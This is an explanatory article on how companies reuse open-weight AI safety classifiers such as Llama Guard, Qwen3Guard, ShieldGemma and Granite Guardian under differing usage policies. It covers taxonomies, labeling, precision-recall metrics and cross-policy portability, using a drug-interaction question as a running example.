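# Using one company's AI safety classifier under another company's rules

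## What a safety classifier does, and why companies need different ones

A safety classifier is a model that labels a message as allowed or not allowed under some set of rules. Companies use safety classifiers to check what people send to an AI system, what the system answers, or both. A safety classifier that is made from a language model and placed before or after another AI system is usually called a guard model. Several companies now publish open-weight guard models, which anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are among the better-known ones.

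A company with a new chatbot can use a larger firm's classifier instead of training its own. It is less clear whether it should, because the larger firm usually built its classifier around a particular behavioral policy, the written rules on what an AI system and its users may do, and the new company's policy is probably different.

### From a written rule to a blocked message

Turning a rule into a blocked message takes several steps. First, a company writes a policy, then breaks it down into a taxonomy, a list of harm categories with definitions. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) list 25 categories for Roblox, the gaming platform where they work. Some, such as child exploitation, would appear on nearly any company's list. Others, such as soliciting donations or steering users off the platform, make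 sense for few companies besides Roblox.

People who know the policy then label example messages, marking each with the category it breaks, if any. For Roblox's test set, three policy experts labeled every exchange, and a label counted only if two of the three agreed, which suggests that the company did not expect its own experts to read the rules identically. Of the set's 2,872 examples, 1,980 break no rule. The largest violating category, illegal and regulated goods and activities, has 124 examples. Intellectual property has only one, which is too few to learn much about how a classifier handles that category.

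A developer then trains a model on examples of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which developers collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples and the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It learns the rule indirectly, from what the unsafe examples have in common. This produces a fixed-taxonomy classifier, whose categories and boundaries come from training and change reliably only with more training. A policy-conditioned classifier instead takes the written policy as an input each time it runs and classifies content according to that text.

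Many classifiers return a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator picks the threshold above which an output counts as a violation. The operator separately decides whether to block the message, show a warning, pass the case to a human or only log it. OpenAI lets developers decide whether and how to use its model's conclusions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, points out that the rules of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have separated automated blocking from enforcement since November 2026, so a block does not by itself mean that a user broke the policy.

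A guard model can screen the user's message, the main system's answer, or both. An input guard checks the message before it reaches the main system. It can stop jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) and attempts to extract personal data, which saves the cost of running the main system on them. An output guard checks the answer before the user sees it, and it matters most when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful reply. It also adds delay. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains that the operator may have to hold back the whole answer until the guard has checked it. Some products screen only the message or only the answer, while a single model can also score both in one call.

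### One question put to three services

Suppose a user asks whether a certain recreational drug is dangerous in combination with the antidepressant they take. This example will come back throughout.

A general assistant should answer with safety information: how serious the risk is, what the warning signs are, and when to call for help. A children's game should block the exchange and escalate it to a human, because a child who asks this may be in trouble and a game character should not handle it. A drug harm-reduction service exists to answer exactly this question, so it fails at its job if its guard model blocks the message.

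The message and the danger to the person asking are the same in all three cases, but a classifier that returns one label for the message will be wrong in at least one of them. The general assistant and the harm-reduction service both allow the question, but if the user then asks how much they could take, the assistant might reasonably decline to name a dose, while the harm-reduction service might regard a frank answer as the safest one.

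Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version in force since November 12, 2026, bans illegally producing, acquiring, selling or distributing controlled substances. Asking about a dangerous combination is none of those. But the 2024 version also banned facilitating the *use* of illegal and controlled substances, and a strict labeler could have counted advice on taking a drug more safely as facilitating its use. A classifier trained on labels made under the older wording might still apply that boundary today, with no outward sign that it does.

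Anthropic also treats recommendations to start, stop or adjust a medication as high-risk, and requires a qualified person to review them before they reach the individual. If a harm-reduction service running on Claude told someone to skip tonight's antidepressant, this rule would apply regardless of what the rule on drugs permits. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) similarly prohibit tools that give tailored advice requiring a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The drug question can therefore fall under two rules at once, and combinations of rules are a known source of errors. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on requests that required a chatbot to handle several policies in one response, using 30 simulated organizations with their own lists of allowed and prohibited content. The error rate across the models was 33.1%. That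 figure does not apply to classifiers, which the paper did not test, but the drug question is the same sort of request.

Even a single company needs different rules for some content if it serves both adults and minors. Nandwana and colleagues give dating as an example of content that may be fine in a product for adults but inappropriate in one for users under 18. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17.

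### Where the AI companies themselves disagree

Large AI companies have roughly the same rules on child sexual abuse material, but their rules on sexual content between adults differ. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content, including depictions of sex acts and erotic chats. OpenAI, in the policies effective November 20, 2026, bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualizes minors, but lists no ban on sexual content between consenting adults. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) has no general ban either, but it forbids sexual depictions of real people and the sexualization of children.

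Someone labeling examples from the published usage policies alone would mark an erotic story about two fictional adults as a violation for Anthropic but not for the other two companies. Those companies' models may still refuse to write the story. Usage policies govern what customers may do, and OpenAI sets the behavior of its models in a separate document, the Model Spec.

On politics, by contrast, OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and also prohibit using the tools to decide which voter should get which message. Anthropic's June 2024 policy forbade promoting a particular candidate, party or position. The current version instead prohibits deception, such as fake endorsements,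 false voting information and automated calls that hide their artificial origin. Rijo reports that the November 2026 rewrite also dropped a rule against personalized vote or campaign targeting. An honest campaign that wants to match messages to voters therefore breaks OpenAI's rules but no longer breaks any blanket rule of Anthropic's.

Anthropic is stricter on sex and OpenAI is stricter on campaigning, so adjusting the threshold on a borrowed classifier's overall harm score can't turn one company's boundary into the other's. A lower threshold might get most of the way there if one company were stricter on everything. Separate thresholds for each category would help somewhat, but not with a rule like OpenAI's on campaigning, under which a person may get help drafting a speech they will deliver themselves but may not have the same sentences turned into mass emails. A classifier given only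 the text has no information about how it will be distributed.

### Counting the mistakes

People compare classifiers by counting each one's errors against labels they accept as correct. Prevalence is the share of content that breaks the policy. In an invented test of 1,000 messages, 50 of which break the policy, the prevalence is 5%.

| | Breaks the policy | Allowed by the policy |
|---|---:|---:|
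| Classifier flags it | 40 | 20 |
| Classifier lets it through | 10 | 930 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that break the policy, which is 40 / (40 + 20), or 67%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier catches, which is 40 / (40 + 10), or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.73. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy is a poor guide by comparison, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time, while this one is right 97% of the time.

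All of these numbers are calculated at a single threshold. Lowering it makes the classifier flag more messages, so recall rises or stays level while precision usually falls. Plotting precision against recall at every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under this precision-recall curve summarizes the classifier's performance across all thresholds. One common way to calculate the area is to move down through the thresholds, multiply each gain in recall by the precision at that point, and add up the results. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an area roughly equal to the prevalence, which is 0.05 in the test above. An area of 0.5 would therefore be far better than chance on that test, but about the same as chance on a test where half the messages are violations.

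Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose the same classifier moves from a service where 5% of messages break the policy to one where 1% do, and it still catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags about 2% of allowed messages. Its precision drops from 67% to around 28%, only because there are now many more allowed messages for each violation.

Different products can tolerate different errors. Artificial Analysis suggests that child-safety and clinical tools should favor recall, while consumer chat and creative tools should favor specificity, the share of allowed content that gets through (930 out of 950 in the table, or 98%). This is a sensible general rule and suits the children's game, but it suits the harm-reduction service poorly, because a false alarm there turns away somebody who wants to know whether tonight's pills could hurt them. For that service, blocking too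 much is itself a safety failure.

The larger problem with all these measures is that they depend on whose policy was used to label the messages. Suppose 30 of the 40 correct flags in the table, and 5 of the 10 misses, were drug-safety questions. A harm-reduction service now relabels the same 1,000 messages under its own policy, which allows those 35. The 30 that were flagged become false alarms, bringing the total to 50, and the classifier catches 10 of the 15 remaining violations. Precision falls to 17% and F1 to 0.27, although the model hasn't changed. A classifier's portability is the degree to which it gives correct labels under the policy of a company other than the one it was made for. A high score on the first company's test is weak evidence of portability.

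### Four things a company could share

"Sharing a classifier" can mean sharing the trained model, the taxonomy, the policy text or the software interface. A company can share one of these without the others, and people who argue about common standards do not always mean the same one.

A classifier's rules may be built in during training. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that receives no policy when it runs, because training has already fixed the boundaries of its 14-category policy. Another company that used this model would also be applying those boundaries. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with a default taxonomy, but an operator can narrow it, expand it or supply new rules at the moment of use, so two companies could run the same model with entirely different rules.

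Two companies that share a taxonomy may still classify the same message differently if the categories aren't defined in detail. For example, the prompt that NVIDIA supplies for one of its guard models, as reproduced by Artificial Analysis, lists 23 categories by name only, including "Controlled/Regulated Substances". The drug question is about a controlled substance, but it is unclear from the name alone whether asking about its dangers counts as a violation.

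Whether the drug question is allowed depends on the text of the policy. Artificial Analysis had to write its own policy for models that accept one. The version it gave gpt-oss-safeguard forbids making, acquiring or distributing illegal substances, but makes an exception for sensitive topics raised for education or prevention. The drug question should be allowed under that policy. The company behind the children's game could keep the same category but write a rule that blocks the question.

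The interface is the format in which software sends content to a classifier and gets a label back. Artificial Analysis found that current models answer in several formats, including structured data, harmful/unharmful verdicts and yes/no scores, and it had to convert them all into safe or unsafe before comparing them. A common format would avoid that work and make it easier to replace one model with another, but it would not make the labels mean the same thing. *AdaGuard* (2026) covers guard models that check recorded behavior against user-written rules. Each rule has an identifier whose meaning comes entirely from the policy supplied with it, so the third rule in one company's logs may be unrelated to the third rule in another's. Even a fixed set of labels can be interpreted in more than one way. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from the Chinese developer Alibaba, returns Safe, Controversial or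 Unsafe, and the *Iris Content Guard* evaluation scored it twice, once counting Controversial as a violation and once not.

People who want to reuse safety classifiers across companies propose three main approaches. One is to agree on common harm categories, so that the same classifier and tests can serve many companies. Another is to share the model and let each company supply its own policy, which is close to what Nandwana and colleagues favor because they think no taxonomy fits every product. The third is to train a dedicated classifier on the company's own labels. OpenAI promotes a model that reads a company's policy, but acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

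## Finding out whose rules a released classifier already contains

A company that downloads a guard model also gets the maker's decisions about what to forbid. Makers usually publish the category names and a short definition of each. Other details can matter as much as the definitions but are harder to find: how the labelers treated borderline cases, what the standard prompt contains, and how readily the model flags a message when the classification is uncertain.

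The first Llama Guard is a good classifier to practice on because Meta described nearly every step of making it. Meta has replaced it several times since 2023, so its rules are not current.

### The first Llama Guard

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) divided harmful content into six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. They called this a sample taxonomy because no standard existed. The taxonomy has no category for privacy, copyright, elections or medical advice, so a company with rules on those subjects would have needed another way to enforce them.

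The rule on controlled substances covers statements that encourage people to illegally produce, transfer or consume them, or that could help people do so. It names tobacco, alcohol and cannabis as well as illegal drugs. If a user asks the harm-reduction service whether a recreational drug is dangerous with their antidepressant, the question should pass because it doesn't encourage or help anyone to take anything. An answer that describes the danger and explains when to call for help should pass too. But the service exists to also explain how someone who is going to take the drug anyway can lower the risk. On a literal reading, that explanation violates the rule because it could help a person consume an illegal drug.

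The word "illegally" is also ambiguous, because the rule doesn't name a country. A 19-year-old can legally drink in most of Europe but not in the United States. The labelers presumably had American law in mind, but an adopter in Spain can't tell that from the wording.

The self-harm rule is stranger. If a person expresses or implies an intent to harm themselves, any response that doesn't link to appropriate health resources is a violation, "even if entirely supportive". This is defensible for a general chatbot, whose maker can't know whether a kind reply will help or make things worse. But a crisis service might want its system to keep the person talking for a while before it offers a phone number, and every reply before that would violate Meta's rule. The rule could also affect the drug question. If the user's wording hints at a deliberate overdose, a correct and sympathetic explanation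 of the danger must also link to health resources.

To turn the rules into training data, Meta's team took the opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. An internal Llama model wrote replies to them, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, the staff who try to provoke harmful behavior from its models, then labeled the prompt and the reply separately as safe or unsafe and gave each a category. The team set aside a random quarter of the 13,997 labeled pairs for testing.

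The pairs are unevenly spread. Criminal planning has 3,915 prompts and controlled substances 566, while suicide and self-harm has 89 prompts and 96 replies. The model therefore had around 72 violating replies from which to learn the unusual rule about supportive answers, and around 24 were left to test it. Llama Guard scored 0.943 on those replies (area under the precision-recall curve), but a score from so few examples is weak evidence that the model learned the rule as written. It may have learned only to recognize replies that encourage self-harm.

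### Labelers, prompts and thresholds

IBM is unusually open about who labeled its data. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 labelers, all in US states. Eight were in Florida, and all but one had a college degree. Three people labeled each example. They were told to mark a prompt as unsafe if it fell into one of six categories or was "unsafe by common-sense", so the common sense of 18 people in the US decided the cases the categories didn't cover. One of the paper's examples of a harmful prompt is "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" A thief might ask that, but so might someone locked out of their own phone, and a phone company's support assistant could hardly use a guard model that blocked the question.

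*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google built its guard model of that name from about 134,000 raw examples. Of these, 14,000 came from Anthropic's data, and Google's Gemini model wrote most of the rest. IBM also started from Anthropic's prompts. Three of these makers therefore trained partly on questions people had put to one company's chatbot. If their classifiers agree about a message, that is weaker evidence of a shared norm than if each maker had collected its own questions.

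A guard model can also inherit judgments from the language models used to build it. For ShieldGemma, an early version of Google's Gemma helped choose which examples the human raters would see, favoring those it was unsure about. Alibaba relied on its own models even more heavily. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, had several Qwen models vote on labels for examples that no person had labeled, checked the votes against a small set of human labels, and trained another Qwen model on the result. The votes matched the human labels well, with an F1 above 0.9, but voting won't reveal errors that the Qwen models share. The team also used a Qwen translation model to translate examples into 15 more languages, which spreads the same judgments to places where people might judge differently.

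The default prompt is easier to inspect. In Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma, the hate speech guideline makes an exception for positive mentions of a protected person or group. The exception begins "We do allow", where "we" means Google. A company that copies the guideline unchanged adopts Google's exceptions as well as its bans. Rewriting it is also risky, because Google warns that the model is highly sensitive to the guideline's exact wording.

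Thresholds are harder to see. Llama Guard answers with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and a company that reads only the word effectively uses a threshold of about one half. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page explains how to use the probability of the first word as a score and choose a threshold instead. Google's headline F1 scores for ShieldGemma use the best threshold for each test. A company can't find the best threshold for its own traffic until it has labeled some of that traffic.

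The balance of safe and unsafe training examples also affects how readily a model flags content. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the share of safe examples, their model became more permissive about borderline cases. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports the same pattern in versions of Llama Guard 3 retrained for Taiwan. The version trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe prompts, compared with 0.2% for the version trained on a realistic mix, in which about 7% of prompts were unsafe. The first Llama Guard's data was also close to evenly split, with 48% of prompts unsafe.

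A single default can be stricter in one language than in another. According to the copy of Meta's model card in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model catches 69% of violating answers in English and wrongly flags 11% of acceptable ones. Across seven other languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Thai, the averages are 43% and 3%. Meta probably didn't intend this difference, but a Spanish-speaking company that keeps the default should expect the model to be more lenient than it is in English.

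### Four current guard models compared

The table below compares the kinds of harmful content that four companies' models cover. The entries for Llama Guard 4 come from Meta's model card, and those for Granite Guardian come from IBM's documentation. The table omits IBM's checks for factual errors and faulty tool use because they don't concern harmful content.

| Subject | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | ShieldGemma | Granite Guardian |
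|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Making or using regulated substances, under non-violent crimes | Unauthorized production, under non-violent illegal acts | No category | No category |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | Own category | No category | No category | No category |
| Violence | Violent crimes against people or animals | Instructions for violence, and depictions of it | Harm to others, under dangerous content | Content promoting physical, mental or sexual harm |
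| Firearms | Producing unlicensed firearms | Making, acquiring or using weapons | Accessing or building firearms | No category |
| Self-harm | Own category, including disordered eating | Own category, including other dangerous activities | Under dangerous content | No category |
| Sexual content | Erotica, with separate categories for sex crimes and child exploitation | Any sexual imagery, references or descriptions | References to sexual acts, except sex education | Explicit or suggestive material |
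| Hate | Own category | Under unethical acts | Own category | Social bias |
| Insults and swearing | No category | Under unethical acts | Abuse of another person, under harassment | Profanity |
| Politics | False information about how elections work | Deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures | No category | No category |
| Privacy | Own category | Own category | No category | No category |
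| Copyright | Own category | Own category | No category | No category |
| Defamation | Own category | Under unethical acts | No category | No category |
| Jailbreaks | No category | Own category, for prompts only | No category | Own category |

An empty cell for Granite Guardian means less than one for ShieldGemma, because IBM's model also has a general criterion for content "considered generally harmful". IBM designed this criterion for companies that want to use the model without any setup. It could catch messages about drugs or self-harm, but its definition doesn't help predict which ones. The criterion for unethical behavior is similarly broad, since it covers anything that violates moral or legal standards.

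For the drug question, Llama Guard 4 looks like the worst fit for the harm-reduction service. Advice on lowering the risk could count as enabling someone to use a regulated substance, and Meta also forbids specialized medical advice and any suggestion that a dangerous activity is safe. Even the general assistant's cautious answer could count as medical advice. The user's question is harder to classify, because all 14 of Meta's definitions begin with "Responses" and describe what an answer may not do. An adopter that screens questions has to guess how Meta's labelers applied those definitions to questions. Google avoids this problem by supplying separate wording for prompts and answers.

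Qwen3Guard's definition mentions producing drugs but not taking them, so its wording suits the harm-reduction service better. However, its self-harm category includes details of dangerous activities that could lead to serious injury or death, which might cover frank advice about a risky drug combination. ShieldGemma has no rule on drugs, only a broad one on harming oneself or others.

Even American companies define the same kinds of harm differently. Google's examples of dangerous content include "accessing" a firearm, which covers a customer asking a hunting shop's assistant how to buy a rifle. Meta's example is producing an unlicensed firearm. Google's hate policy protects people on the basis of age and veteran status, while Meta's list has neither but includes serious disease. Competing models typically follow other policies, so Meta doesn't consider a direct comparison fair and leaves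 them out of its published results.

None of the four has a category for honest political campaigning, so a company with OpenAI's rule against mass campaign messages would need something else to enforce it. The children's game may have trouble blocking ordinary swearing. Llama Guard 4 has no category for it, and ShieldGemma's published guidelines cover abuse aimed at a person but not swearing that isn't directed at anyone, although Google did include profanity in the model's training.

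### Qwen3Guard's political category and middle label

Alibaba defines its "Politically Sensitive Topics" category more narrowly than the name suggests. The category covers deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, when the information could deceive the public or cause social harm. Many companies outside China could accept that rule, and a German company might welcome it because Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany.

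The definition doesn't appear in the standard prompt, which lists the categories by name only. What the model flags under this category therefore depends on its training, and an adopter who reads the definition may expect a narrower filter than it gets. The report also doesn't specify who decides what is demonstrably untrue about a government's actions. China's regulation of political content in AI services may have influenced the category, but the report doesn't give that as a reason.

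Alibaba's test set for political content gives some idea of how far its boundary is from other companies'. The set has 1,412 prompts in Chinese, 862 of them labeled harmful. Qwen3Guard's largest model scores an F1 of 88.6 when the middle label, Controversial, counts as a violation. Llama Guard 4 scores 18.9, which implies that it flagged only about a tenth of the prompts Alibaba considers harmful. (Flagging every prompt would score about 76.) Meta has no rule against most political falsehoods, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean Llama Guard 4 is making mistakes, and it would be a problem only for a company that wants Alibaba's boundary.

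In the Taiwanese study, Chu and colleagues at Chunghwa Telecom's research laboratories tested guard models on 665 prompts, mostly from Taiwanese users and a local discussion board. When they counted the label Controversial as a violation, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 prompts, 18 of them about politics. One asked an AI model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and what it meant for Taiwan. The Taiwanese labelers considered this ordinary civic discussion. The prompt doesn't ask for falsehoods or for help in deceiving anyone, though a cautious labeler might object to inventing a statement for a real president. Chu and colleagues also point out that prompts about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Taiwan and Singapore, even though people speak Mandarin in both.

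The Controversial label is supposed to help with disagreements like this. Alibaba defines it as covering content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. An operator can treat that content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In the Taiwanese test, strict mode had about three times as many false alarms as loose mode, so loose mode would have left roughly 7 of the 21. It would also have missed more of the prompts that the labelers considered unsafe.

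The way Alibaba produced the Controversial label limits its usefulness abroad. The team split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, a strict one inclined to answer Unsafe and a permissive one inclined to answer Safe. Each pair then labeled the other half, and an example became Controversial if the two models disagreed. (The report describes the strict models as having extra safe examples, which is inconsistent with its finding that extra safe examples make a model more permissive.) The label therefore marks cases close to Alibaba's boundary between safe and unsafe. A topic that is routine in Taipei but clearly unsafe by the standards in Alibaba's data would get Unsafe from both models, and loose mode would still block it.

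Qwen3Guard also labels each flag by category, so an adopter could have its software ignore flags labeled only as political. This would be more precise than loose mode, which also relaxes the rules on self-harm and weapons. It would fix the Taiwanese false alarms only if the model had put them in the political category, and the adopter would lose whatever protection it had against deliberate political falsehoods. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not account for regional laws and social norms, and that it has no mechanism for adapting to a different policy.

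### Do these releases impose their makers' norms?

Chu and colleagues want regional communities to set their own AI safety standards "rather than accepting boundaries imposed by dominant languages". Critics of a particular classifier maker could likewise object to boundaries imposed by its company policy or its country's laws.

The best evidence for this view is how widely people reuse defaults. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a software wrapper that puts the 14 hazard categories into every call, so a developer can use Meta's list without reading it. When Chu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes with no policy of its own, they gave it Llama Guard's prompt. They wanted to avoid relying on someone else's boundaries, and they did change the boundaries, but they still labeled their Taiwanese data with categories that follow Llama Guard's.

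Adopters also rarely see enough of the labeling rules to object to them. IBM published its instructions to labelers, but they fit on a page and leave a lot to common sense. The harm-reduction service can't tell from a short definition whether Meta's labelers marked advice on reducing a drug's risks as safe or unsafe. It would have to run such advice through the model to find out, and it would think to do that only if it already suspected a problem.

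However, these models are open-weight, and users don't have to keep the default rules. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, notes that users can configure Llama Guard 4's category list each time they run it. When Meta trained the first Llama Guard, it sometimes removed the violated categories from the prompt and changed the label to safe, to teach the model to judge only by the categories it was given. IBM goes further and lets users write their own criteria. In Granite Guardian 4.1, released in April 2026, the user's text replaces the built-in criterion in the prompt. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* page gives the example of a rule that every line must start with a capital letter, which is unrelated to IBM's safety norms. The page also advises testing custom criteria before relying on them.

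However, dropping a category can also remove rules a company wants to keep, and this problem has grown since the first Llama Guard. That version had a separate category for controlled substances, which the harm-reduction service could have removed, but doing so would also have allowed instructions for making drugs. In Llama Guard 4, drug crimes share a category with fraud, theft and hacking, so removing the rule on drugs also removes the rules on those other crimes.

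Retraining is more precise and needs less computing power than one might expect. Inan and colleagues retrained the first Llama Guard on ToxicChat, a public set of labeled chatbot messages that follows different rules. With a fifth of the training data, it did about as well as an ordinary Llama model trained on all of it. Chu and colleagues retrained Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 examples with a single graphics card. The original had missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts in their test, often because the hostility was in local slang or in a mock-innocent question format popular on Taiwanese forums. The retrained model caught 94% and made almost no false alarms. The test and training examples came from the same pool of data, so these figures measure how well the model learned Chunghwa's labels, and it could do worse on new traffic.

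Labeling took the most work. At least two people read each of 2,939 real prompts, and annotators also checked around 2,600 that a language model had written. Outside norms still influenced the data, because the team used scores from Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service to decide which prompts people should review, and it drew its safe examples from those that scored low. If both American tools gave a Taiwanese insult a low score, it could have entered the training data as an example of acceptable speech.

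Some companies build their own guard model, as Roblox did. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes another, built by the software company ServiceNow. Its 16 harm categories come from an existing research dataset. ServiceNow gave mostly practical reasons for building it. The company wanted one model to catch both harmful content and attacks on AI systems, and it objected to some models' licenses. This is evidence that companies can build their own guard models, but not that they do so because they reject a vendor's norms.

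There seems to be no published count of how many adopters change the categories, retrain the model or switch to another. The documented cases come from companies with research teams that write papers. These cases probably overstate how common changes are, because a small firm that kept every default has no reason to publish. Download figures don't record what people did with the model afterward. Companies that host guard models for customers receive the prompts, so they could report what share of requests use the maker's category list unchanged.

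On present evidence, it is too strong to say that a classifier's maker imposes its rules on a large company with its own labelers, since that company can change nearly everything. The claim is closer to the truth for a small company with no labeled examples, which has the same legal and technical freedom but may not know which of the maker's rules it disagrees with until users complain. Users are more likely to complain about a blocked question than about a harmful answer that got through.

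## Measuring what is lost when a fixed classifier moves to another company's rules

A small company that uses another company's guard model wants to find out where it disagrees with the maker before users complain. Public test scores may not show this, because they measure agreement with the policy behind each test set's labels, which may differ from the company's own. They are still easy to obtain, since makers publish them and anyone can rerun the tests.

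### What a public test score measures

OpenAI's moderation test set, which many guard model makers use, has 1,680 messages. Its labels follow the categories of OpenAI's moderation interface, a service that scores text for other companies' software. In 2023 the interface had eleven categories, covering hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but not drugs or weapons. If a message in the set asked how to buy cocaine, flagging it would count as a false alarm, although Meta's labelers would presumably have marked it as unsafe.

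Matching up the categories only partly solves this. Inan and colleagues, who tested the first Llama Guard, note that some categories have no counterpart. For example, Google's Perspective API, a tool for screening online comments, has no category for self-harm. Even when two companies share a category, one may apply it more strictly than the other. The Llama Guard team therefore ignored categories in its overall comparison and used each service's highest category score as its score for the message. This method is lenient because a service that flags a suicidal message as hate speech gets full credit.

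Another company's test set differs in both its text and its rules. Llama Guard's training and test examples came from a single pool, so its score on its own test set benefits from familiar text as well as familiar rules. Measuring the effect of the rules alone requires labeling the same text under both companies' rules.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, measured this loss with 62 pairs of images and five policies. Under the most permissive policy every image is safe, and under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss, 59% are unsafe. They trained a general image-reading model on labels from the strictest policy, and its F1 under that policy rose from 70% to 84%. Under the other four, the changes ranged from a 7-point drop to a 4-point gain. Training on the most permissive policy produced a model that labeled every image safe, even though the test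 supplied the relevant policy text each time. It was therefore always right under that policy and had an F1 of zero under the rest. This is an extreme case, because the training data contained no unsafe labels, and the test is small. But the images were the same under every policy, so unfamiliar content can't explain why the gains didn't carry over.

### Llama Guard and OpenAI's interface on each other's tests

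Inan and colleagues ran Llama Guard and OpenAI's interface on both companies' test prompts. The numbers are areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Classifier | Meta's test set | OpenAI's test set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 |
| OpenAI's moderation interface | 0.764 | 0.856 |

Each classifier scores higher on its own company's test set than on the other's, by about 0.1. Comparing the two classifiers on the same set (within a column) is safer than comparing one classifier's scores across sets (within a row), because the sets differ in difficulty and in their share of violations, which affects this measure. Llama Guard leads by 0.181 on Meta's set and trails by only 0.009 on OpenAI's.

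This asymmetry probably exists because Meta's taxonomy is broader. It covers most of what OpenAI's categories cover, and adds drugs, weapons and criminal planning. A broad classifier can do well on the test of a company with narrower rules and still not suit that company. A test set collected around OpenAI's categories probably contains few messages about drugs, so it would hardly show whether Llama Guard blocks too many of them.

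In the other direction, OpenAI's interface scored 0.764 overall on Meta's prompts but only 0.085 on those about controlled substances. Random scores would get about 0.07, so the interface was close to useless for enforcing Meta's drug rule. It did almost as badly on guns and illegal weapons, scoring 0.035 where chance would give roughly 0.02. Drug prompts make up only about 8% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's data, so a near-total failure on them barely affects the overall score. A company mainly concerned with drug dealing could choose the tool based on that score, even though it would miss nearly all of the drug dealing.

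The area under the curve also doesn't show the effect of the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, OpenAI's interface had a precision of 87% on Meta's test, about the same as Llama Guard's 88%. But its recall was 25%, against 86% for Llama Guard, so it missed three quarters of what Meta considered unsafe. A lower threshold would catch some of what it missed.

Inan and colleagues also gave Meta's policy to GPT-4, a general-purpose model with no training on Meta's labels. It reached an F1 of 0.816 on the same test, compared with 0.389 for the interface and 0.872 for Llama Guard. GPT-4 flagged too much, with a precision of 72%, but its F1 was an early sign that a capable model with the right policy text can do better than a dedicated classifier with the wrong taxonomy.

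### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Llama Guard's score of 0.847 on OpenAI's test already reflects some adaptation, because the team replaced Meta's categories in the prompt with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions. With Meta's categories, it scored 0.837. When the team also added two to four examples for each of OpenAI's categories, including safe messages that resemble violations, the score rose to 0.872, higher than that of OpenAI's own interface.

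Swapping the whole policy raised the score by only 0.010. The policies may overlap so much that there was little to correct, or the model may have judged mostly by what it had learned in training and made little use of the new text. The overall score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If two policies agree on 97 of every 100 test messages, a classifier that follows the new policy perfectly and one that ignores it will differ on only 3 of them, and ordinary mistakes on the other 97 could easily hide that difference.

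The larger gain from examples is also ambiguous. Examples can show the boundary more precisely than a short description, but they can also show the model what the test messages look like.

A more recent result has the same problem. *CompanionSafe* (2026) covers safety in AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. It tested Llama Guard 3 on 1,391 companion dialogues, both with the default policy and with its own 13-category policy. Accuracy was 73.11% with the default and 73.04% with the replacement. About 70% of the dialogues were safe, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been nearly as accurate. The new policy may also have corrected some labels and spoiled about as many others, leaving accuracy level. Either way, a company that had rewritten its policy for this classifier would have gained no overall accuracy.

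A Hugging Face user's experiment is more informative because it used a rule unlike anything in the classifier's training. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, celmore25 describes giving Llama Guard 2 a prompt with two custom categories, one banning political topics and the other banning engagement with competitors of the bank JP Morgan. In the test conversation, a customer asked about savings rates and then asked what would happen "if I did that with goldman sachs". The model kept returning "safe".

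A reply from Meta's account gave the scores behind that answer. With the original prompt, the model's score for "unsafe" was 0.020. Meta then rewrote the competitors category to also ban mentioning competitors and to name Goldman Sachs as an example. It left the politics category unchanged, and the score rose to 0.148. Adding a note to the conversation that Goldman Sachs competes with JP Morgan, and that the conversation therefore engages with a competitor, raised the score to 0.202, which was still far below one half even though the prompt now practically contained the answer.

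The score rose sevenfold after one edit, so the model did respond to the text, but not enough to change the label at the usual threshold. Meta acknowledged in its reply that Llama Guard 2 might not generalize well to categories far from normal content moderation, and suggested retraining it or choosing a different threshold. A threshold of 0.1 would have caught this message. But before changing anything, a bank would need to know how many harmless messages would also score above 0.1, which one example can't show.

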